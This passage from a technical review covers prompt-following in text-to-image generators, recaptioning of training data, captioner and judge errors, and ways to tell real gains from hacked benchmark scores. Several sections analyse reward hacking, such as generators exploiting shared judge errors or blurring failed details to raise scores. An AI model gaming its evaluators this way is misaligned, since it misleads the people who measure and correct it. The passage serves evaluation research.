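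Recent generators score around 0.90 on GenEval, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). Hu, Bell and Zheng wrote 801 much harder prompts to find out what still goes wrong. For example, generators must draw 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. Under the strict scoring, a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The table shows the percentage of pictures that passed for two leading generators, and for one of them after a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had rewritten the prompts.

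| Kind of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantities and measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Results the model must work out | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| All nine kinds | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how often ordinary requests fail. GPT-Image-2.5 did far better at prompts such as the dice when rewritten versions spelled out more of the answer, so it could already draw many of these scenes but couldn't work out what they should contain. Rewriting did not improve its results on spatial prompts, which suggests that the difficulty there is in drawing the scene.

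Prompts with many requirements are also still hard. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested FLUX.2 Klein, a smaller version of FLUX.2, on GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval. The model met 79 percent of the individual requirements but scored only 34 percent on whole prompts, where one clear failure brings the score for a prompt close to zero. Errors compound across requirements, so a model that independently met each one 79 percent of the time would get all of five right only 31 percent of the time.

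Choosing the best of 32 pictures raised the whole-prompt score to only 42 percent. This may be partly because the program choosing the picture fails to select correct ones, as Bhatnagar found in a similar test. Mun and colleagues' system checks each requirement separately, then has the same generator either edit the picture or start again. It reached 71 percent with an average of about 14 generations or edits per prompt. FLUX.2 Klein can therefore fix much of what it gets wrong in a single attempt when it can correct one error at a time.

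There is less evidence about negation than about the other failures. Mun and colleagues handle "no cars" by running a car detector and rejecting the image if it finds any, but they don't report how often generators break such instructions. A detector reward could penalize forbidden objects in the same way, so the swap test would be easy to run.

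## Do better training captions make models follow prompts?

A generator can learn to put a cup on the left from captions that give the cup's position, as well as from a reward. Since 2023, most developers have used a captioning model to rewrite their training images' captions, which is called recaptioning. Controlled comparisons show that recaptioning makes generators follow prompts better. However, a generator trained this way learns what words mean from the captioning model's output, including its mistakes.

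### What web captions leave out

Most captions in large image collections are alt text, which web pages attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, point out that alt text conveys a picture's purpose on the page and need not describe it. In one example, the alt text for a picture of a dinner plate and a glass of wine was "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas". Accurate captions also omit a lot. Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, list the usual omissions: the number and position of objects, their ordinary colors and sizes, any lettering, and background objects such as the sink in a kitchen.

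In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute these gaps to the ordinary rules of conversation. People write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because counting takes effort and few readers care about the exact number. They don't write that a cat is left of a dog because that would suggest the order matters, and they don't mention things that are absent from the picture. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B for words that signal such details and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 1.7 percent of the captions give a count, 0.1 percent a position and 0.1 percent a negation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

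A generator learns which pictures go with which captions. If pictures of two, three and six cats are all captioned "cats at a window", the generator learns nothing about numbers from the caption. Wrong captions do more harm, because the generator learns to ignore some of the words. Suppose a tenth of the captions that mention a dog belong to pictures without one. A generator that fit this data perfectly would leave out the dog a tenth of the time when a prompt mentioned one, although a high guidance scale could offset some of this. This is a specification failure rather than reward hacking, because the generator has no score to exploit.

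### How recaptioning works

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI used recaptioning to build the generator DALL-E 3. They started with a captioner, a language model that also receives an image. Training maximizes the probability it gives to each word of a caption:

L = Σⱼ ln P(wordⱼ | earlier words, image)

After training on web captions, the captioner also tended to leave out details. The team therefore trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and trained a second version on long captions that also covered the surroundings, lettering, style and colors. At about the same time, Segalis and colleagues at Google adapted an existing captioner with human-written captions for only 100 images.

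The captioner then describes every image in the training set. One image of a bathtub had the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Its new short caption was "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor", and the long one also mentioned three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant.

Next, developers usually mix in some of the original captions. Each time an image is used in training, the program picks the original or the new caption at random, with fixed odds. Betker and colleagues did this because a captioning model's output has patterns that are hard to notice, such as starting every caption with "a" or always ending with a period. A generator trained only on such captions may work badly when a user's prompt lacks those patterns.

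Finally, when someone uses the generator, a language model expands their short prompt into a description like those used in training. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 turned "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a paragraph about a large bird swooping toward a trembling scarecrow in a sunlit field.

### Does it work?

Segalis and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 10 million images, once with the original alt text and once with rewritten captions, so extra training alone could not explain a difference. Raters counted a picture as a success only if it strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities. The prompts came from MS-COCO, which contains plain descriptions of photographs, and DrawBench, which is deliberately difficult.

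| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Further training on alt text | Further training on new captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pictures, MS-COCO | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Successful pictures, DrawBench | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% |
| Counting error (lower is better) | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Position score | 57.6 | 57.4 | 62.4 |

The new captions clearly helped, though more than half of the pictures still failed even on the plain prompts. The position score is the weakest evidence because it relies on CLIP. In an example from Segalis and colleagues, the original model responded to "a pizza near a pineapple" by putting the pineapple on the pizza, while the retrained model put it beside the pizza.

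The paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), reports a similar test. The team trained two identical models for 250,000 steps, one on original captions and one on an even mix of original and synthetic ones, and scored both on GenEval:

| Category | Original captions (%) | Even mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.0 | 93.8 |
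| Two objects | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Counting | 33.4 | 41.6 |
| One color | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Position | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Two colored objects | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Overall | 43.3 | 49.8 |

The two models had the same design, but the scores for position and for two colored objects more than doubled, so at least some of those compositional failures came from the captions. Scores for combining and counting objects improved, while the two simplest categories got slightly worse. The position score was still only 18 percent. Tuning with a detector reward later raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's position score to 99 percent, so better captions did not make the reward unnecessary.

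Betker and colleagues tested the mixing ratio by training models on 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent synthetic captions. They stopped the 65 percent run early because it was far behind. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher CLIP score, though the plotted scores differ by less than one point on a scale of 100. DALL-E 3 used 95 percent. No run used only synthetic captions, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping 5 percent original captions helped. The reasons for keeping them are the argument about captioner habits and a concern in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper that a generator might forget concepts outside the captioner's knowledge.

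DALL-E 3 then scored much higher than two other generators:

| Benchmark | DALL-E 3 (%) | DALL-E 2 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | 81.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| T2I-CompBench, colors | 81.1 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| T2I-CompBench, shapes | 67.5 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| T2I-CompBench, textures | 80.7 | 63.7 | 55.2 |

Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so these gaps do not measure the effect of captions alone. The gain from expanded prompts is more informative. It was 10.6 points for DALL-E 3, compared with 3.4 for DALL-E 2 and 4.2 for SDXL, as one would expect if training on long descriptions had taught DALL-E 3 to use them.

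### Accuracy or detail?

Long captions give a captioner more chances to make errors. In *Precision or Recall?* (2024), Cheng, Patel and Yang compared the effects of accuracy and detail using 8,012 images that people had described region by region. They made captions longer by adding descriptions of up to three regions, and less accurate by having a language model alter some of the sentences. They trained the generator PixArt-α on each version of the captions and tested it on T2I-CompBench.

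| Captions | Average score | Score for positions |
|---|---|---|
| Short, every sentence altered | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| Long, every sentence altered | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| Short, all correct | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| Long, all correct | 0.347 | 0.199 |

On average, short correct captions did better than long altered ones, even though the short ones had about a third as many words. Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than detail. For positions, though, the long altered captions did better. Altered sentences were usually still mostly right, so the long captions probably contained more true statements about where things were.

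In *CAPEval*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They had ten captioners describe the same images and used each set of captions to further train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, keeping everything else the same. They also checked each captioner's output against human-verified checklists of facts about 300 images. Coverage was the share of the facts that a caption mentioned, rightly or wrongly, and precision was the share of those mentions that were right. For example, a caption that mentions 60 of 100 facts and gets 45 of them right has 60 percent coverage and 75 percent precision.

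Precision predicted how well the trained generators followed prompts, and coverage added nothing statistically significant. Among the open captioners, precision ranged from 45 to 86 percent. In the fit for Stable Diffusion 3.5, each additional point of precision corresponded to about 0.19 points of benchmark score, so the whole range corresponds to roughly eight points. A larger captioner wasn't always better, since in one model family the version with 4 billion parameters produced slightly better generators than the one with 8 billion. Ten captioners are a small sample. The precision measure also counts only facts on the checklist, so a caption can include an invented object without losing precision.

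Varied captions also help. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a captioner wrote five descriptions of each image, and choosing one at random worked better than always using the captioner's top-ranked one. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *i1* that using several captions per image helped most when there were few images.

### Longer text without more information

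Once captions are accurate, making them longer may add little. Chen, Deng and colleagues tested this at ByteDance with the generator BAGEL in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). They made 15 kinds of caption from the same detailed annotations and trained a separate copy of the model on each, with the same images, starting weights and amount of training. Three were prose of increasing length. The other twelve were in JSON, a format with named fields, and listed each object's attributes, position and relations in varying detail.

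They measured the information in a caption by how much easier its words are to predict for someone who can see the picture. A vision-language model calculated the probability of each word with and without the image, and the program added up the differences over the words that carry content:

GPG = Σⱼ [ ln P(wordⱼ | image, earlier words) − ln P(wordⱼ | earlier words) ]

GPG stands for grounded perplexity gain. A word the model could have guessed from the rest of the sentence adds almost nothing to GPG, but an unexpected "purple" before "bench" adds a lot if the bench is purple.

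Longer prose left the final training loss almost unchanged, while more structured fields lowered it. Across all 15 runs, the loss followed a nearly straight line, with a correlation of −0.984:

loss = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × GPG

We would expect some relation like this, because the network predicts an average over the pictures that fit a caption, and a more specific caption leaves less error. More usefully, GPG ranked the caption formats very accurately, and the gains also appeared in the generated pictures. The strict whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 rose from 46.8 with the simplest structured format to 57.7 with the fullest.

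Chen and colleagues wrote their longer prose captions to describe the same core facts as the shorter ones, so the experiment shows that padding doesn't help but provides little evidence about prose that adds facts. In a more informative later comparison, they retrained Qwen-Image and its prompt expander on the same images with either prose or structured captions. The GenEval 2 score was 56.2 with prose and 72.5 with structured captions. They acknowledge that the structured captions differed in both content and organization, so the format alone may not explain the gap. They also trained each of the 15 BAGEL models only once and did not refit the formula for Qwen-Image.

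### Why short prompts can fail

People don't type paragraphs, so a generator trained on long captions meets unfamiliar input as soon as someone uses it. Zeng and colleagues measured this by training models on different mixtures of long and short captions. They tested each model on GenEval's short prompts, on the same prompts repeated twelve times, and on versions that a small language model had expanded into a paragraph:

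| Share of long captions in training | Short prompts | Repeated 12 times | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

A generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on short prompts. Zeng and colleagues nearly tripled that score by repeating the prompt, which added no information but brought its length closer to that of the training captions. A low score on short prompts can therefore come from unfamiliar input, even when the generator is able to draw the scene. Chen and colleagues found that length alone is useless, but they tested a different change, lengthening the training captions without adding facts.

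Expanding the prompts worked best, so Zeng and colleagues decided to train only on long captions and expand every prompt. Segalis and colleagues, whose generator had to handle prompts as users typed them, chose a mixture of long and short captions. In their tests, long captions improved counting and positions, short ones made the pictures more realistic overall, and an even mix kept most of both benefits.

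An expander also makes choices for the user. In an example that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 to imitate, a request for a frog playing dominoes became a request for a frog playing against an elderly raccoon. A short prompt leaves most of the picture open, so some invention is unavoidable, but a user who wanted only a frog would have to ask again. Expansion can also make test results harder to interpret. When people compared how well DALL-E 3 and other models followed the prompt, they saw GPT-4's expanded text, so their votes don't show whether the expansion matched the original request. The DrawBench figures for expanded prompts avoid this problem because the judge saw the original prompts.

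Much of a generator's apparent skill can now come from the expander. Chen and colleagues kept a version of Qwen-Image fixed and changed only the language model that wrote its structured prompts. The share of correct pictures on GenEval++, another test of composition, rose from 46.4 percent with the smallest language model to 86.8 percent with the largest.

### The captioner becomes the specification

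Developers now often skip the small set of human captions and give written instructions to a vision-language model instead. These instructions determine what the generator can learn from the captions. For *Lens*, the captioning model, which captioned 800 million images, is told to describe objects, attributes and relations, but only "possibly" the number of each object. It is also told not to write statements such as "no visible text". This keeps useless remarks out of the captions, but also removes sentences that could teach the generator what "no" means.

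*SeFi-Image* (2026) instructs its captioning model to put accuracy ahead of richness, leave out uncertain details, and describe abnormal content instead of normalizing it. The last instruction matters for artifacts, particularly when some training images come from other generators. If the captioner calls a three-armed toy just "a teddy bear", the generator learns that a teddy bear may have three arms. Mentioning the extra arm in the caption lets the generator learn to draw one only on request.

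Instructions do not prevent all captioning errors. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a work in progress, used GPT-4o to check whether the objects named in captions were in the pictures. GPT-4o could not find 17 percent of the objects named by one captioner, 20 percent of those named by another, and 19 percent of those in the original web captions. But the web captions named only about two objects each, while the synthetic ones named six or seven. Recaptioning therefore increased the number of invented objects per picture from about 0.4 to more than one, though it increased the number of correctly named objects by more.

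DALL-E 3 shows how such errors reach the generator. Its captioner was unreliable about positions, and Betker and colleagues say this made DALL-E 3 unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also made up species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 drew specific species unreliably. These admissions seem to contradict the paper's earlier conclusion that synthetic captions have no downside. Betker and colleagues based that conclusion on CLIP scores, which are poor at detecting either kind of error.

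New captions can also lose facts that the old ones contained. In one of Segalis and colleagues' examples, the alt text identifies a motorcycle as a 2013 Ducati Monster, while the short rewritten caption calls it "a green benelli motorcycle". The long caption describes the colors but gives no make. A generator trained on either new caption would not learn the correct name. Keeping some original captions preserves such facts, though it also keeps some captions that describe their images poorly.

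### Copying errors and multiplying them

The same flawed vision-language model can caption a generator's training images or score its outputs. Its errors have different effects in these two roles because the generator learns to imitate a target when trained on the captions, but to maximize a score when trained on the reward.

Suppose a cup is to the left of an umbrella in half of the training pictures and to the right in the other half, and a captioner gets the side right 70 percent of the time, with random errors. Then 70 percent of the pictures captioned "left" show the cup on the left, and a generator that fits the data perfectly will put the cup on the correct side 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that whenever a picture has "six" written on it, the captioner reports six turtles, however many there are. If one in a thousand pictures captioned "six turtles" has "six" written on it,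 the generator will draw a picture like that about once in a thousand attempts at the prompt "six turtles".

Now let the same model act as a judge. A cup on the correct side earns 0.7 on average and one on the wrong side 0.3. A picture of six turtles earns 0.6, because the judge sometimes miscounts, and one of eight turtles with "six" written above them earns 1.0. Both gaps are 0.4, so with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the ideal tuned generator multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring picture by exp(0.4 / 0.05), or 2,981:

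| Picture | After imitating the captions | After maximizing the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the correct side | 70% | 99.99% |
| Eight turtles with "six" written above | 0.1% | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but the contrast is general. A model trained to imitate reproduces each error about as often as it occurs in the captions. A model trained to maximize a reward can avoid random errors, because the correct picture still scores higher on average, but it can make a rare, consistent error its usual output. This helps explain why a detector reward improved object positions so much more than better captions had. It also explains why recaptioning alone cannot cause reward hacking. Its errors are specification failures, but training never searches for more of them.

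Prompt expansion can reintroduce reward maximization, because developers also tune the expander. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) describes an expander that first learned by imitation, and this stage raised Qwen-Image-2.1's overall benchmark score from 54.4 to 61.5. Its developers then trained it with a reward for visual design. The risk is that an expander trained this way learns to drop users' details, as Lim and Gandelsman's prompt rewriter did when HPSv3 provided its reward.

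Chen and colleagues were wary of using a judge's score directly as a reward for their expander, because the judge accepted some bad pictures and rejected some good ones. They used the judge only as a strict filter. When a picture passed, the expander learned to imitate a second model that could see a real image matching the prompt. GPT-5.4 then compared pictures made with each version of the expander with those from the untrained one, and the table shows wins minus losses as a share of 150 prompts:

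| Final stage of the expander's training | Net preference (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7 |
| Imitation without the filter | 33.3 |
| Judge's score as the reward | 36.7 |
| Imitation with the filter | 42.0 |

The direct reward still helped more than unfiltered imitation, so there is no sign of severe hacking in this run. Combining the two worked better than either alone, though with 150 prompts the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

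### When the captioner and the judge make the same mistakes

Vision-language models often both write the training captions and grade the generated pictures, so an error shared by captioner and judge can go unnoticed. Suppose a captioner consistently confuses left and right in a fifth of pictures, perhaps those where a person faces the camera. A generator trained on these captions would get the side wrong in a fifth of its pictures, so people would pass 80 percent. A judge with the same confusion would pass all of them, because it misreads the same kinds of pictures that the captioner mislabeled. A judge that was wrong equally often, but at random, would pass 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which would at least show that something was wrong.

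Tuning on the first judge's score would not correct the fault either. The mirrored pictures already get the highest score, so tuning would not push the generator to produce fewer of them. Better captions from the same model would not help, and both the training loss and the benchmark score could keep improving while the fault remained.

Captioners and judges probably share faults because they learn from similar text. Kamath and colleagues found that counts, positions and negations were underrepresented in the training data of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, even though some of that data was synthetic. They estimate that 6.0 percent of the text in LLaVA-1.5's data involves counting, 4.7 percent positions and 1.4 percent negation, all higher shares than in LAION. On tests of these skills and of reasoning about time, open models scored 54 points below people on average. No experiment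 in this literature has measured how often a captioner and a judge fail on the same pictures.

Cheng and colleagues compared three captioners and graded the accuracy of their captions with LLaVA, which was related to one of the three. They acknowledge that this may have favored LLaVA's captions. Betker and colleagues noticed that their judge, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, was no better than chance when a prompt specified a number of objects. They therefore had people compare the pictures too, and DALL-E 3 still ranked first.

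Other sources of information can break the loop. Kamath and colleagues found that annotators gave two to three times as many counts and positions when they followed the instructions used to collect the data for LLaVA and Molmo as when they followed an older instruction for the same images. Chen and colleagues added specialized networks to their captioning system because general vision-language models often confused the left and right sides of the body. One network locates each person's joints, another estimates depth, and a third outlines the objects. A vision-language model still writes the final caption, but it no longer relies on appearance alone to tell left hands from right.

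## How can one tell a real improvement from a hacked score?

Preference tuning optimizes the training reward, so the reward rises whether the pictures get better or worse. To find out whether the pictures improved, a developer needs a held-out measure, which is a score or human judgment of the model that was not used in training. The measure's errors must also differ from those of the training reward, which is harder to arrange.

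### Why a second reward model is weak evidence

Suppose a developer tunes on reward A and checks the result with reward B. Each consists of true quality q, a taste t that both reward models share, and an error of its own:

A = q + t + a

B = q + t + b

A second scorer that was not used in tuning can reveal some hacks. If tuning exploits only errors specific to the first scorer, the first score rises while the second stays flat. But if tuning exploits errors that both scorers share, both scores rise even though image quality has not changed.

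Preference rewards overlap in their components, training data and biases. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor all use CLIP's representation of the picture, and HPSv3's training data includes votes from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues compared a face that Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) drew when asked for an attractive face with one that GPT-Image-2 (2026) drew when asked for an unattractive face. The older picture had visible artifacts, yet ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored it higher. A developer who had tuned on one of these rewards and held out the other three would have seen all four agree. A fall in a related score is more informative than a rise, because it happens despite the shared biases.

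### How a benchmark goes out of date

A benchmark such as GenEval, which checks simple prompts with an object detector, doesn't share the voters' tastes. But its detector is fixed while the generators change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, measured the effect with 23,226 human judgments of pictures from eight generators. Three people judged each picture, answering separate questions about agreement with the prompt and about quality so that one would not influence the other. The table shows the results for six of the generators:

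| Generator | GenEval's score (%) | Correct according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score was about right for the older models but 17.7 points too low for Nano Banana. It put Qwen-Image six points ahead of Nano Banana, although people rated Nano Banana slightly higher. With expanded prompts, people accepted at least 94.8 percent of the pictures from each of the four newest generators, so the benchmark has little room left to show improvement.

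The detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, which differ from the pictures newer generators make. Some of the rules also reject correct pictures. For example, a picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because their bounding boxes overlap too much.

GenEval sometimes rejects correct images, so a generator can gain points in tuning by drawing the same objects in a way the detector recognizes. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, people's acceptance rate was about seven points higher than GenEval's. When Liu and colleagues tuned the smaller Medium version on GenEval's checks, its score rose by 32 points, so wrong rejections probably explain only a small part of that gain.

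Mun and colleagues found further wrong rejections when they tested EPIC, their system for checking and editing pictures. GenEval rejected 227 of EPIC's 2,212 pictures, but a newer judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 190 of those. The 190 included all 16 pictures rejected on two-object prompts and 32 of the 36 rejected on position prompts. GenEval's detector found no stop sign in a picture for "an orange donut and a yellow stop sign", perhaps because it had learned that stop signs are red.

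About 98 percent of EPIC's pictures were correct if GPT-5.5's answers were right and every picture that GenEval passed was correct. But no person checked GPT-5.5's answers, and the audit covered only pictures that GenEval failed, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

*SANEval* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between GenEval's scores and human ratings for six commercial generators. This may be partly because strong generators differ little on easy prompts, which leaves little variation to predict. *SANEval*'s own benchmark reached only 0.22 in the same comparison. The choice of judge can also change a result on the same prompts. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Midjourney 7 highly on T2I-CompBench++, while that benchmark's own specialized models rated it much lower.

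### What GenEval 2 measures

Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts to replace GenEval. Each prompt, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", has 3 to 10 requirements. People judged the best generator's pictures correct on 85.3 percent of individual requirements but only 35.8 percent of whole prompts.

The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per requirement and records the probability p it gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with K requirements, the whole-prompt version is the geometric mean:

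score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

Kamath and colleagues tested how well Soft-TIFA separates correct from incorrect pictures, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Soft-TIFA scored 0.945, and VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, scored 0.924.

*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) points out that this score is not the share of requirements a picture meets. It is also not the share of prompts a generator gets right. Suppose a picture fails one of five requirements and the judge gives the other four a probability of 0.95. The score is 0.06 if the judge gives the failed requirement a probability of 0.000001, but 0.53 if it gives 0.05. People would fail the picture in both cases. A generator could therefore raise its score by blurring a wrong detail so that the judge gives the failed requirement a higher probability.

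VLM judges also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues tested three Qwen models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, on pictures from all eight generators. With VQAScore, each model agreed less with people about pictures from generators newer than itself. Soft-TIFA reduced this decline, though Kamath and colleagues expect it may drift too.

EPIC shows why a large gain on one benchmark needs checking elsewhere. It more than doubled FLUX.2 Klein's whole-prompt score on GenEval 2. Mun and colleagues then tested it on DrawBench, whose prompts are less uniform. A similar automatic score rose from 65 to 78, but people who compared 800 pairs of pictures found no significant difference in faithfulness or quality between EPIC and any of four alternatives, including the plain generator. With about 200 pairs for each alternative, the study could have missed a small improvement, but its results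 make it unlikely that people would notice a gain as large as the GenEval 2 score suggests.

### Leaderboards of requests and of votes

Harder and more realistic prompts can separate generators that older benchmarks score almost equally. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues chose 310 long requests from Arena users, averaging about 430 words, and turned each into a checklist of about 30 questions. The table shows the share of questions that 11 commercial systems passed, along with their scores on DPG-Bench, an older benchmark with shorter prompts, and their ranks in Arena's public vote.

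| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Place in public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 0.970 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 21 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 0.954 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 22 |
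| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 42 |

Ten of the systems score within 0.023 of one another on DPG-Bench, but their scores on the harder prompts span almost 0.25. Even Nano Banana Pro missed about 17 of 74 requirements in one portrait, including one for two pupils in each eye.

Google's Gemini models wrote and answered the questions, and a Gemini model also came first. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, Grok Imagine moved ahead by 0.001, so these results don't establish which of the two is better. A Gemini model still answered the questions in that test, so it checked only for bias from the question writer.

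Public votes are independent of any VLM judge, but voters have biases too. Mannering and colleagues simulated how a preference for attractive faces could affect an Elo leaderboard, using rankings from their study of 47 people. In an Elo system, the winner of each comparison gains K(1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where E is the winner's expected chance of winning. They set K to 64, started both sides at 1,500 points and shuffled the order of the comparisons 10,000 times.

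One simulation compared the less attractive real photographs with the more attractive generated faces. The generated faces scored about 124 points higher, which corresponds to winning 67 percent of comparisons. When attractive photographs were compared with less attractive generated faces, the photographs scored only 12 points higher. The two tests were uneven because the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first and 10 in the second.

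The 10,000 runs average out the order of the comparisons but do not make up for the small number of voters. The effect would also be smaller on a general leaderboard, where many pictures show no faces. If one comparison in ten involved faces and a generator had this advantage only in those, it would win 51.7 percent of all comparisons and lead by about 12 points. That could still change the order near the top, where Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 were two points apart.

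### How far to trust a VLM judge

Ban and colleagues tested models as possible judges on 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator on 93.0 percent of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9 percent. These figures are less impressive given that a judge that always answered yes would have been correct on 70 percent.

It is more useful to know how often a judge accepts a requirement that the picture fails. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B did so for 15 to 19 percent of failed requirements, and the weaker Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 51 percent. If t is the true share of requirements met, s the share of those that the judge accepts, and w the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

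measured score = s × t + w × (1 − t)

For Qwen3-VL-32B, s is 0.99 and w is 0.51. A real improvement in t from 70 to 80 percent would raise the measured score from 0.85 to 0.89. But the score would rise by the same amount if t stayed at 70 percent and tuning produced pictures that raised w to 0.67, so one cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone. Ban and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on pictures from an untuned generator, so w may well be higher for a generator trained against the judge.

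Asking a judge to compare two pictures avoids some problems of scoring them one at a time. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with the same VLM judges. Comparing pairs raised Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement with human choices from 49.1 to 60.5 percent for generated images and from 58.3 to 83.7 percent for edited ones, and its answers changed less across repeated tests. For image editors, pairwise rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with the public leaderboard, compared with 0.36 for separate scores, though the separate scores came from several different papers. The 60.5 percent agreement for generated images is still low, so pairwise judging alone does not make a small VLM reliable.

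A judge may also favor whichever picture comes first. Ban and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge each pair once in each order, so a judge that always chose the first picture would give each generator exactly half the wins. The training reward came from Qwen3.5-27B, a model from a different family. Across 1,899 human votes, people favored the same generator that Gemini 3 Flash did over each of the six alternatives.

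Most such judges check little beyond whether the picture matches the prompt. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows distorted pictures that earlier automatic measures scored too highly, and artistic pictures whose content GenEval's detector failed to recognize. Its judge first checks the picture using a set of questions about the prompt. It then lists the objects and relations in the picture itself and checks whether each looks right, so it could flag a cat's fifth leg even if the prompt doesn't mention legs.

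DynEval agreed with people better overall than earlier judges across 11 benchmarks. However, it was trained on 250,000 evaluations by a Qwen model and no human ratings, so if a generator was trained against a Qwen judge, DynEval is likely to share some of that judge's mistakes.

### Looking for styles that nobody requested

A tuned generator can follow every prompt and still add the same look to all its pictures. A checklist based on the prompt doesn't cover such additions, and voters who see one pair at a time can't notice the repetition.

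*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this directly in generators that learn from a critic, a vision-language model that looks at a failed picture and writes a fuller prompt. When a generator drew three monkeys instead of four, the critic's new prompt corrected the number but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light. Across the experiments, the critic added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59 to 74 percent of its revisions.

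To measure how such additions spread, the team told the critic to add warm sunset light to every revision without changing how it diagnosed errors. They trained generators on the revisions, tested them on ordinary prompts, and had InternVL3.5, which is from a different model family than the critic, check each picture for a sunset. Separate runs used cold light and vintage film.

Before training, only 2.2 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures showed a sunset. After five rounds of training toward what the generator would draw from the critic's full prompt, more than 80 percent did. The GenEval 2 score barely improved, and no one could have detected the increase in sunsets from that score. A second model's measurements correlated at 0.98 with InternVL3.5's.

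Like the errors generators learn from faulty captions, this was a specification failure, not reward hacking. The same probe would work after preference tuning, where the unrequested look might be saturated color or photorealism. But Li and colleagues knew which look to search for because they had planted it, while a developer usually has to discover it first.

### An evaluation plan for one tuned model

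Suppose a developer has tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3 and on a checklist that a Qwen model writes and answers. PickScore and ImageReward are poor held-out measures because HPSv3 learned from the same votes they did. DynEval is also a poor choice because it learned from a Qwen model.

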